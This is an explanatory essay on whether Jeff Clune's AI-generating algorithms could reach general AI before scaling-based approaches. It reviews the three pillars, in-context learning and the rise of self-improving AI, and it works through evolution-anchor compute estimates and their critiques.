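# Would AI-generating algorithms reach general AI sooner than current approaches, and what would that mean for timelines?

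## What is an AI-generating algorithm, and what would it have to beat?

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is a search process meant to produce general AI by learning what people now design by hand: the structure of the system, the rule by which it learns, and the environments in which it trains. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed the idea in 2019. Nobody has built one. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) uses "general AI" to mean roughly AI as smart as humans or smarter, and he declines to define it further.

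Most AI systems today are neural networks: large sets of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts bit by bit until the network does well. Before training starts, someone has to choose the architecture, meaning how the network's units connect, and the learning rule, usually a form of gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They also have to choose a learning environment, which may be a dataset, a task or a simulated world, together with a measure of success. Clune calls these three choices the three pillars and proposes to hand all of them to an algorithm.

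### The three pillars

The best-known pillar is learning architectures, in which a program proposes network designs, trains them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Researchers have written such programs for decades.

Learning the learning algorithm is called meta-learning, and Clune divides the work into two families. One keeps gradient descent as the learning rule and searches for starting weights from which a network can learn any task of a given kind in a few steps. Its best-known method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). The other trains a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next, on many tasks until that activity works as a learning algorithm. The weights then stay frozen while the network adapts to a new task. Either family can in theory express any learning algorithm, but when Clune wrote, limits on memory and computation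 kept the tasks fairly simple.

Both families need tasks, and people provide them. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), standard meta-learning assumes that the range of tasks is fixed, available in advance and representative of what the system will meet later. Clune's remaining pillar, generating learning environments, would remove that assumption by having an algorithm produce the tasks, the reward that defines success in each, and the order in which a learner meets them. Clune thought this pillar was the hardest and the least studied.

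Programs that mastered Go and chess by playing against themselves cover the pillars only partly. Their opponents improved automatically, which is a kind of generated environment, but *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the learning algorithms were designed by humans and stayed fixed. The game stayed fixed too, and Clune observes that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. The pillars are still used to map the field. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses them to set out the path to general intelligence and describes it as very likely that work at the big technology companies will move towards combining them.

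### The outer loop and the inner loop

All three pillars share one structure, a search wrapped around a training run. Suppose an engineer wants a controller for a two-legged robot. In the inner loop, a single network practises in a simulator for a million steps, adjusting its weights as it goes, and ends with a score, such as the distance it walked. The outer loop takes that score, changes something the inner loop held constant, and starts a new learner. After a thousand rounds, it may have found a design that learns much faster than the one the engineer started with. Heaven (2021), in *Getting AI to create itself*, compares this to a school inspector who watches teachers try different techniques, checks which ones raise students' scores, and adjusts the teaching to match.

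The pillars differ in what the outer loop changes. Varying the number of layers is architecture search, varying how the weights respond to a fall is meta-learning of the learning rule, and varying the ground is generating environments. An outer loop that can change the terrain and is scored only on distance walked will converge on flat ground, so a generator of environments needs a different measure of success. Clune calls the choice of that measure a wide open question and says he has ideas to try but no answer.

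The structure also requires a lot of computation. Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and compare totals in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. If training one robot takes 10^15 FLOP, training a thousand candidates takes 10^18, three orders of magnitude more, plus whatever the outer loop itself uses. The increase hardly matters for a walking robot, but a developer that already spends all it can afford on one training run can't pay for a thousand of that size. Its search has to use smaller learners or far fewer of them.

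Clune accepts that the outer loop is slow and wasteful, but he bets that it can produce a fast and efficient learner, just as billions of years of evolution produced people who can pick up a new skill from a few examples.

### Evolution, open-ended search and self-improvement

Clune stresses that an AI-GA need not be evolutionary, despite the comparison with evolution. An evolutionary algorithm, which mutates candidates and keeps the better ones, can run the outer loop, but so can gradient descent, if the mathematics allows the error to flow back through the whole inner training run. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which designs are likely to score well, could also run it, although Clune thinks it would need new ideas to cope with very large search spaces. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) adds a method that was not on his list,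 language-model-guided search, in which researchers repeatedly prompt a language model to propose improved learning algorithms and an automatic test selects among them. Clune also avoids the word "evolutionary" for the tactical reason that many machine-learning researchers had already dismissed such methods.

People would still supply an AI-GA with some ingredients, such as the kinds of artificial neuron available to the search, although Clune at one point describes an AI-GA as bootstrapping itself "from scratch". He hypothesizes that it needs fewer such ingredients than a hand-built general AI does.

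Open-ended search is separate from the idea of an AI-GA, though people often confuse them. It keeps producing new problems and new solutions instead of stopping at a fixed goal. The standard example is life on Earth: gazelles make it possible for cheetahs to survive, cheetahs do the same for the microorganisms inside them, and the process has no set endpoint. An AI-GA doesn't have to be open-ended. Clune imagines one that aims to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and halts when it succeeds. Conversely, a program that composed new kinds of music forever would be open-ended but would never generate general AI.

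He does expect the open-ended version to work better, because a search aimed at a distant goal gets no useful feedback at the start. He borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who point out that anyone who tried to breed human intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria would see the same score every time. A goal can also reward steps that lead to a dead end.

By 2026 the terminology had changed again, and *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, by Clune, treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. He has co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to pursue it. The two ideas are better kept separate. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving the process that produces its successors, so that each round helps the next, whereas the outer loop of an AI-GA could run unchanged from beginning to end. Companies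 also use the newer term differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies apply it whenever AI feeds back into the improvement of models, and others only when the process is fully autonomous.

### The routes it would have to beat

Clune contrasted his proposal with what he called the manual approach, which he divided into two phases. In Phase One, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as a better form of memory, a better way to explore, or a way to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. His very partial list has dozens of entries. In Phase Two, researchers must combine the blocks into a working mind. Clune thought this phase had been neglected. A component may work well with some components and badly with others, and a machine with hundreds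 of opaque, interacting parts would be very hard to debug. The successful combinations he knew of had roughly six to thirteen blocks. Small academic teams that publish a few papers a year are also poorly suited to a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

He mentions one more route, the "mimic path", in which neuroscientists try to copy animal brains in as much detail as they can; his example is the Blue Brain project. He doubts that this route will be the fastest, because a faithful copy has to include biological detail that is demanding to reproduce and that a simpler substitute might replace, and because working brains are hard to observe.

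The main competitor in 2026 is the scaling-based approach, which doesn't match any of these paths as Clune described them. Developers take a large network of a fairly standard design, pretrain it on vast amounts of human text and other data, train it further by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then repeat this with more computation. Few people had this in mind in 2019. In May 2020, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, which was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that networks kept improving with size, which surprised most observers, including him. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, dates an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 in an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference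 without transforming what AI can do. Days later, The Decoder (2025) reported, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, attributes a growing share of the gains to post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training on data.

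Scaling does not fit neatly into Clune's scheme. It is not an AI-GA, because people choose the architecture, the learning rule and most of the training material, but it also has not needed a Phase Two in which somebody combines hundreds of modules. Clune anticipated something like this, writing that if a few simple building blocks turned out to be enough, the result would look more like a success for AI-GAs than for the manual approach. That seems too generous to his own side, since it would credit automated search with a result it did little to produce.

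The line between AI-GAs and current approaches is also getting harder to draw. In a later talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune named pretraining as a likely essential ingredient of AI-GAs. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, says that its model Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

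### Three meanings of "faster"

Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely to produce general AI first, though with high uncertainty, mainly because he expected learned systems to overtake hand-designed ones as computing power grew. The abstract of a talk he gave at the NeurIPS conference the same year, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, is bolder and calls AI-GAs "the fastest path".

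The route that needs less computation may not be the first to reach general AI. Clune concedes that the manual approach is more compute-efficient, but he still expects AI-generating algorithms to get there first. The manual approach can stall because researchers lack a necessary idea, while the other route may need only more chips. The manual approach could also win, and Clune admits that he does not know whether enough computation will be available before it succeeds.

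The search-based route matters for timelines to the extent that it brings the date of general AI forward. Suppose scaling would produce general AI in year S and search would produce it in year G. General AI arrives in the earlier of those years, so search brings the date forward by S − G years if it wins and has no effect if it loses. A route that is unlikely to win can therefore change the expected date more than one that is likely to win, if its margin would be large enough. To use invented figures, a search-based route with a 60% chance of winning by six months brings the expected date forward by less than four months, while one with a 20% chance of winning by ten years brings it forward by two years. This calculation assumes that work on search takes no researchers or chips away from scaling. If it does, S moves later.

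The years S and G are unknown, so a forecaster can offer only a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. A timeline might put 10% on general AI by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060 (invented figures again). Its median is 2035, but quoting that year alone leaves out most of what the forecaster believes, including a 20% chance that general AI arrives after 2060 or never.

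The level of AI a forecast refers to matters as much as the spread. A forecaster should give an earlier date for AI that can do half of the work people are now paid for than for AI that beats people at everything they do, because the first is a lower bar. Two forecasts a decade apart may therefore be compatible if they refer to different levels.

The choice of definition can also favour one route over the other. Clune bets that general AI could emerge entirely inside simulated worlds and then learn about the real one quickly, because the search selected for fast learning. Such a system might at first know no human language and have no marketable skills. It would already count as general AI under a definition based on the ability to learn, but not under one based on paid work until it had caught up. A language model trained on human text starts with language and some marketable skills but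 is weaker at learning new things.

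## Why might search reach general AI first, and how has the case held up since 2019?

Clune stated his claim in weaker and stronger forms. In the abstract of his 2019 paper, he calls the manual path and the AI-GA path roughly equally promising, but later he says an AI-GA is more likely to get there first. In his conclusions, he argues that even someone who gives AI-GAs a 1% to 5% chance should want a matching share of research money to go to them. The claim that an AI-GA is more likely to arrive first needs much more support than this funding argument, which needs very little, and most of the evidence about which path is faster appeared after he wrote.

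### Evolution as a proof of concept

Clune describes the AI-GA route as the only one we can be certain will work, because it has already worked once. Darwinian evolution, which he calls a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind, without any definition of intelligence to guide it.

Evolution shows that a blind search can produce general intelligence if it runs for long enough in the right conditions, so the approach could work in principle, though not necessarily quickly. Clune calls the amount of computation evolution used unfathomable, and an AI-GA would have to be a drastically shortened version of the process. He predicts that researchers will find the necessary shortcuts. But nobody knows which features of life on Earth led to general intelligence, so a shortcut might remove one that was needed.

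Evolution's single success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, so they would see the same history whether evolution produces intelligence on most habitable planets or on one in a trillion. Clune nearly concedes this when he writes that one benefit of building AI-GAs is that we could learn how likely intelligence is to emerge when the conditions are right.

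The human brain is encouraging for the other routes too, including designing general AI by hand, because it shows that a physical machine can be generally intelligent. Evolution also shows that a process can produce such a machine without an engineer.

### Learned systems and hand-designed ones

Clune's main historical argument is that people first try to design an intelligent system by hand, then design some parts and let a machine learn the rest, and finally find that learning the whole thing works better. His clearest example is computer vision. In the early decades of AI, researchers tried to write programs that could see, with poor results. They then designed only the features, the patterns a program looks for in an image, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Two famous sets of features were HOG, which summarises the directions of the edges in each patch of an image,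 and SIFT, which picks out distinctive points that stay recognisable when the image is rotated or resized. From around 2012, researchers had enough data and computing power to let neural networks learn the features as well. The learned features performed better and suited many visual tasks.

Clune saw learned features replace hand-designed ones in speech recognition and translation too, and he expected the same to happen to architectures and learning algorithms. That expectation is an extrapolation. The networks that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 learned their features, but people designed the networks. The example therefore supports giving up hand-designed features, but it is much less clear that it supports giving up hand-designed learners.

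Since 2019 the trend has continued in what models learn but mostly stalled in how they are designed. Language models learn grammar, facts and programming from data, without anyone writing rules for them. But they still use the transformer, a design that human researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation, called attention, draws information into each position in a text from the other positions, weighted by their relevance. Automated search has also found good architectures, including several that Clune cited, but none of comparable importance. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, an account of a 2026 essay by Jack Clark, reports that paradigm shifts like the transformer have not yet come from AI systems. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that attempts to have models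 train and improve new models have brought minor improvements, without big creative leaps.

Even a perfectly reliable trend would not show that search will reach general AI first. Clune expects learned systems to win eventually, but in the near to middle term he expects the manual path to produce better systems, just as HOG and SIFT worked better than learned features before 2012. In computer vision, the early lead of the hand-designed approach did no lasting harm to the learned one, because research continued and the better method took over. In a race to general AI, the manual path could finish first while it is still ahead.

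Suppose hand-designed systems score 50 on a scale of ability and gain 1 point a year, while learned systems score 20 and gain 5 points a year. The learned systems catch up after seven and a half years, at a score of 57.5. If general AI requires a score of 70, they reach it in 10 years and the hand-designed systems in 20. If it requires only 55, the hand-designed systems reach it in 5 years and the learned ones in 7. We can't tell from the history of computer vision whether general AI requires more or less ability than the level at which learned systems catch up.

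### The bitter lesson

Clune expected the crossing to come in time because computing power was growing. He cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued that simple algorithms that can use massive amounts of computation win in the long run. Sutton called this the "bitter lesson" because it means much of the knowledge researchers carefully build into their systems ends up not mattering. An AI-GA would need an extraordinary amount of computation by 2019 standards, but it could use new computation as soon as it became available.

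The lesson has held up very well, and scaling is close to a pure application of it. But this removes much of the advantage that Clune claimed for search. In 2019 he was comparing a route that could make use of more computation with one that depended on a long series of human insights. The main competitor can now make use of more computation too, and more directly, because the computation goes into one learner instead of being divided among many candidates, most of which the search discards.

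The success of scaling also makes Clune's concession that the manual path uses computation more efficiently more damaging to his case. He wrote that if vastly more computing power suddenly became available, he would be much more confident that AI-GAs would win. Today a developer could use that extra computing power for a larger training run. Search would regain its advantage if scaling began to waste extra computation, for instance because developers ran short of useful human data. That possibility is a reason to keep the premise that more computation favors search, but the premise now depends on a problem for scaling that Clune did not need to assume.

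### How many parts did it take?

One way to check whether people had to combine dozens or hundreds of building blocks is to count how many candidates from Clune's own list a transformer language model uses. It uses attention, skip connections (which let a signal bypass a layer), layer normalisation, an activation function, well-chosen initial weights, an optimiser such as Adam, a learning-rate schedule and regularisation. It trains by unsupervised learning, on raw data without human labels. All of these are on the list or fall under one of its entries, and reinforcement learning after pretraining adds a few more. The total is around a dozen, within the range of six to thirteen that Clune said researchers had already combined.

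Clune's list also includes planning, causal reasoning, theory of mind and models of the world. Language models learned these abilities in training, to the extent that they have them, so developers did not have to build a separate module for each. Clune had expected this learning to happen inside an AI-GA rather than in a network designed by people.

This also affects Clune's hypothesis that an AI-GA would need fewer building blocks than current approaches. In 2019, it seemed that an AI-GA would need a few and current approaches would need hundreds. Current approaches now seem to need perhaps a dozen, and the number for an AI-GA is unknown because nobody has built one. Clune does give examples of what it might start with: neurons that can change how fast other connections learn, separate niches between which solutions can move, and populations of agents within each niche.

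A dozen parts have not produced general AI either. If Sutskever is right that something important is still missing, Phase One is not over. The missing pieces could then be numerous and hard to combine, though that looks less likely than it did in 2019.

### Small teams and the Apollo programme

The organisational part of the argument has a mixed record. Clune thought scientific culture would have to change before anyone could begin an Apollo-sized project. When he wrote, even DeepMind and OpenAI, which were large and well funded, mostly ran smaller teams on separate projects.

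Clune was right about how big the undertaking would be. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) describes the specialists who build a frontier model: data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who take toy models to production scale, people who find or generate training data, and teams that check the result for safety. But the need for large organisations did not delay the work for long, because companies were willing to create them. These people mostly have to keep enormous training runs working and supplied with data, which is hard, but they don't have to make hundreds of mental modules fit together, as Clune had feared.

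His other claim was that small teams could start work right away on algorithms that might produce general AI. This still seems right as far as staff size goes. His own company, Recursive Superintelligence, had fewer than 30 employees when it announced itself in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). But a small team can still be expensive. In addition to that funding, the company has a computing deal with Amazon, announced in July, worth $410 million over several years.

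### Learning in context

The development since 2019 that best fits Clune's theory is in-context learning, which nobody set out to produce. A language model can perform a task it has not seen before after being given a few examples in its prompt. Suppose someone gives a large model four film reviews, with the label "foo" after each favourable one and "bar" after each unfavourable one, and then adds a fifth review with no label. The model will usually supply the right label, although these words never had those meanings in its training data. The examples change the model's internal activity but not its weights.

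This is almost the same mechanism as in the recurrent networks in Clune's second pillar, which also learn new tasks with frozen weights. But a researcher deliberately sets up a collection of tasks and trains those networks to learn them quickly.

The mathematics shows why ordinary language-model training can have the same effect. A meta-learner of this kind sees a sequence of examples from each task, and training minimises its total error, averaged over tasks:

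average over tasks of Σₜ error(example t, given examples 1 to t−1)

A language model sees a sequence of words from each document (strictly, words and fragments of words), and training minimises

average over documents of Σₜ −log p(word t, given words 1 to t−1)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. If we treat each document as a task, the two expressions have the same form. Both reward a learner for using the early part of a sequence to do better on the later part. A story about an invented town, for example, contains names that the model can't have memorised, and it can predict them on page ten only if it picked them up on page one. Over an enormous number of documents, gradient descent favours weights that make the network good at learning from what it has just read.

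Pretraining acts as the outer loop and reading a single context acts as the inner loop, without anyone adding a separate search. In a March 2023 interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Clune called GPT "an amazing meta-learner" and said this was one of the great surprises of the approach.

In-context learning is good evidence for Clune's view that machines can learn how to learn, and that people need not design every learning algorithm by hand. It is also evidence that a dedicated search may be unnecessary, at least for this part of the problem. One training run produced a learner, while an outer loop of the kind described earlier might have needed thousands of runs. In-context learning also postponed the problem Clune considered hardest. He had pointed out in 2019 that meta-learning shifts the burden from designing learning algorithms to designing environments, but the internet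 already contained a huge variety of implicit tasks in text that people had written for other purposes.

In-context learning has limits. The model loses what it learned when the context ends, unless someone stores it or trains on it, and humans still choose gradient descent as the training method. Clune also expects AI to need more advanced meta-learning before it can explore and do science.

### Does the success of scaling count for Clune or against him?

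Clune would count the success of a simple system as a success for the AI-GA approach. He bases this on an analogy with physics, where theories that once seemed to need many separate parts have sometimes turned out to be cases of a smaller, more elegant framework. He describes the AI-GA approach as the quest for a set of simple building blocks, "so true unification would validate it."

Scaling is arguably the unification Clune had in mind. One architecture and one simple training objective replaced separate systems for translation, summarisation, question answering and much else, and learning replaced hand-built linguistic knowledge. The resulting models even learned a learning algorithm of their own. Someone who read Clune in 2019 and concluded that researchers should rely on learning instead of building modules would have been well prepared for what followed.

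The opposing case rests largely on Clune's own words. In the same 2019 paper, he names transformers, along with memory modules and hierarchical controllers, as examples of the building blocks that the manual approach tries to create and that an AI-GA would learn for itself. When discussing safety, he writes that training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text would never make it suddenly become sentient, however much computation was used, but that an AI-GA project might. Sentience isn't the same as intelligence, but he was clearly grouping text generation with the narrow tasks. In the 2023 interview, after GPT-4's release, he said that most people in machine learning were still on the manual path. His examples of their work were residual connections, layer normalisation, the Adam optimiser and attention, all of which are used to build or train transformers. If these belong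 to the manual path, it is hard to see how their success can count for the AI-GA path.

The case for search involves a broad claim and a narrow one. The broad claim is that learning from a few simple principles will beat assembling many hand-designed modules. The narrow claim is that automated search over architectures, learning rules and environments will reach general AI before people do by designing these themselves. The broad claim has held up very well since 2019, but it would now be hard to refute, because only a general AI made of a great many hand-combined modules would count against it, and the leading developers aren't trying to build one. It also doesn't help in choosing between search and scaling, since it is compatible with either one reaching general AI first.

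Clune's narrow claim would be wrong if a company reached general AI with a model whose architecture, learning rule and training tasks people chose, however few principles the model rests on. That has not happened, so the claim is still open. But it is probably less likely to be true than it seemed in 2019, when the alternative was a slow search for hundreds of parts followed by years of assembly. The approach that appeared instead has progressed much faster than that, and Clune's arguments gave no particular reason to favor search over it.

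Many projects will combine manual design with search, and Clune expected that it would often be hard to tell which path a project belonged to. One way to judge such a project is to estimate how much later the system would have arrived if people had made the choices that the search made. If the delay would have been only a few weeks, search made little difference, however the developers describe the system.

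### From three pillars to self-improving AI

Clune's view has moved towards combining AI-GAs with human data. In 2019 he spent one paragraph on the idea that an environment generator could use the internet to find images to classify, videos of skills to imitate and textbook problems to solve. He presented this as an interesting way to speed up his third pillar. In January 2020 he joined OpenAI to lead a large effort on AI-GAs, and one of the projects that followed made human data look much more important.

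The project was Video PreTraining (VPT), which Clune described to TalkRL. His team wanted an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, which takes a human over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with random actions, which practically never produce a pickaxe, so the agent gets no reward to learn from. Online videos show people playing the game but don't record which keys they pressed. The team therefore paid contractors to play for between a few hundred and a few thousand hours while software recorded their actions. They used these recordings to train a labelling network that inferred each action from about two seconds of video on either side of it. This is fairly easy. For example, if a character has just left the ground, the player probably pressed the jump button.

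The labelling network then filled in the missing actions in about eight years' worth of online video. A second network, with roughly half a billion parameters, learned to predict the player's next action from the past alone, as a language model predicts the next word. This network could play the game in a general way, and reinforcement learning then taught it to make the pickaxe. Clune said that without the pretraining, even a planet-sized computer probably wouldn't have been enough.

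TWIML AI's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (December 2022) still presented his theory as having three pillars. By March 2023 he had added a fourth, training on human data. He called it an optional "accelerant" and said that one could try to do without it, but that this would probably take a long time. "Optional" seems to understate its importance if his remark about the planet-sized computer is right. That remark suggests that an AI-GA without human data would be at a severe disadvantage in a race, though it doesn't show that search from scratch is hopeless, because it concerned one task and one rather unintelligent way of exploring.

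Clune told TalkRL that "GPT alone will not be enough." People don't know how to cure cancer, so a model that learns only from human data is unlikely to provide a cure. To find one, it would have to choose experiments, carry them out and learn from the results, and he thought this would require the original pillars. But he also thought that using GPT inside an AI-GA might let AI-GAs succeed decades sooner than they otherwise would. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar combination, in which open-ended systems build on foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data). They went further than Clune by arguing that open-endedness is essential to any superhuman AI. Even if they are right, it might not be necessary for human-level AI, which could arrive first.

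By 2026 Clune was stating his view more firmly. In a May 13 post announcing the new company, he described its aim as AI that conducts experiments on how to improve itself, and wrote that, as he had said in 2019, "this will likely be the fastest path". He left out the high uncertainty he had attached to the claim then. The company's announcement also dropped "likely". The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes it as stating that recursively self-improving AI, by means of open-ended algorithms, *will be* the fastest path to superintelligence. Funding announcements tend not to hedge carefully, and Clune now has a financial interest in the answer.

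In his longer 2026 essay, Clune defends working on self-improving AI despite the risks, partly because, he argues, humanity will inevitably build it. He gives no new argument about speed. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine that society would decline to pursue this path if it turned out to be the fastest, but in the essay he no longer attaches that condition.

The claim has changed in meaning as well as strength. The 2019 argument was about learned systems replacing hand-designed ones. On its website, Recursive describes the same trend as hand-designed methods giving way to "AI-driven processes", a broader category that would include a language model writing code for a human research team. There is a lot of evidence for this kind of automation. For example, Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, notes Anthropic's statement that AI writes more than 80% of its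 code. But such a model is a product of scaling. If it discovers a better architecture, both routes will have contributed, and Clune's 2026 claim is better understood as being about the next stage, in which AI systems doing research in an open-ended loop will get further, sooner, than human researchers who keep scaling by hand.

Clune is optimistic about that stage. He told Schlak that self-improving AI is where image generation was a decade ago, and that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refinement. The analogy is not very reassuring, because image generators could learn from a vast supply of existing pictures and anyone could see whether the output looked right, while research results are much harder to judge. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is "the real gap". An AI that can't tell whether its latest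 change was an improvement may get stuck after the first round of the loop. Yang also pointed out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should try to improve.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, think that full self-improvement is dangerous and may take a while to achieve. They advocate instead building AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. If they are right that this is more achievable than full self-improvement, the fastest route would, for some time at least, keep human researchers involved in the research process that Clune wants to automate.

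## How much computation would the search need, and when could it be available?

Biological evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence. To judge how much computation an AI-GA would need, forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how much evolution used and how much of that a deliberate search could avoid.

### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six estimates, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.

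She multiplies a length of time by a rate. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the rate she uses nematodes, tiny worms that exist in enormous numbers. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment, and she takes 10^21. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so she credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second. This gives

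10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^25 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms. But there were far fewer humans for almost all of evolutionary history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so the calculation uses a worm as the typical ancestor.

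All of these inputs are rough. The worm population alone could be off by a factor of ten either way, and there is no settled method for converting neural activity into FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt that collects criticisms of the estimate, notes that published figures for the human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

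In AI-GA terms, the figure also counts only the inner loop, in which individual animals live and learn. It leaves out the computation needed to run the outer loop (natural selection) and to simulate the world in which the animals live.

### Why Cotra treats it as a loose upper bound

Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, and a 10% chance that more is needed, though she says 25% would be defensible for the latter. She puts only a 10% chance on the evolution anchor being the best guide to the true requirement.

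One of her reasons is that AI systems have already matched some evolved abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in training. At 10^25 FLOP per second, evolution performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled small jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or two seconds of evolution.

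These comparisons are less favourable to search than they look. GPT-4 learned from text written by people, and AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so both started with material that evolution and human culture had already produced. They show that learners designed by people can be very efficient when they have human data, but a search that started from scratch would have neither a human-designed learner nor human data.

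Her other main reason is that evolution was wasteful. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, not on saving computation. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal could die in a flood while a less clever one survived. An engineer could use smaller populations and test for the desired ability directly.

Cotra thinks such improvements would justify a lower figure, but she leaves her central estimate at 10^41, partly to allow for computation she may have missed, such as simulating the cells that came before true neurons. For the smallest animals, simulating their DNA might also take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

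### The cost of simulating a world

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), Sempere objected that re-running evolution would require simulating a world to provide stimuli for the neurons, just as a Go program needs a board as well as a network. He did not know how detailed that world would have to be. At the low end, he suggested the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. A model of the whole Earth could exceed the power of existing supercomputers.

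Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation the environment would add. Running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware for an atmospheric simulation would add about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But these estimates assume that 10^21 worms share a single copy of Minecraft or a single atmosphere, so they hardly test the objection.

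People who defend the anchor have answered Sempere by setting a computing budget for the simulated environment. If it gets 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second, less than half of what the neurons use, then spreading that over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres gives each 10 m × 10 m square nearly 10^12 FLOP per second, about what a good graphics card provides. That is probably enough for detailed physics on the scale of a large animal. Divided among the worms, however, the same budget gives each only 4,000 FLOP per second. Simulating each worm's surroundings at 10^11 FLOP per second would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP.

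So the objection matters a great deal if the search has to begin with worms in a detailed world, but not much if it can begin with larger creatures or use a simple world. Cotra expects environments to need much less computation than the agents in them. This is true of text, and nearly true when a learner's main surroundings are other copies of itself, because the compute budget already includes those copies. But the environment's share of the computation could grow, because better ways of training neural networks don't reduce the computation a physics simulator needs.

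*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes Sempere's objection much further. Natural selection acts on DNA, and an animal's neurons affect its survival in the same way as its heart or its gut does. On this argument, there is no reason to count the neurons and ignore the rest. The post allows one FLOP per second for every atom, with 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. (The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct as a probable typing error.)

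Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution took and the computation people would need to get the same result by similar means. The figure of 10^60 refers to the first, but only the second matters for an AI-GA. Nobody would build one by simulating organisms atom by atom. Clune predicts that abstraction, which means leaving such detail out of the simulation, will save many orders of magnitude. He is surely right about atoms, but a shortcut above that level might leave out something that mattered.

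### The cost of luck

Even a faithful re-run of evolution that needed little computation would probably fail if intelligence arose on Earth by luck. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), analyse the selection effect that, as discussed earlier, weakens evolution as a proof of concept. Observers will always find that intelligence arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. The same effect applies to estimates of the computation needed. If evolution produces general intelligence on one suitable planet in N, a re-run succeeds one time in N, and the expected computation is N × 10^41 FLOP. This would make little difference if N were 10, but would make the method useless if N were 10^1000.

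Other species provide some evidence about the size of N. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, although their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. He offers three explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be one very unlikely step between an octopus or a chimpanzee and a human. Or the flatworm may have been lucky to have an unusually extensible kind of brain. In that case all its descendants share the luck, so the number of them that became intelligent is not evidence about N.

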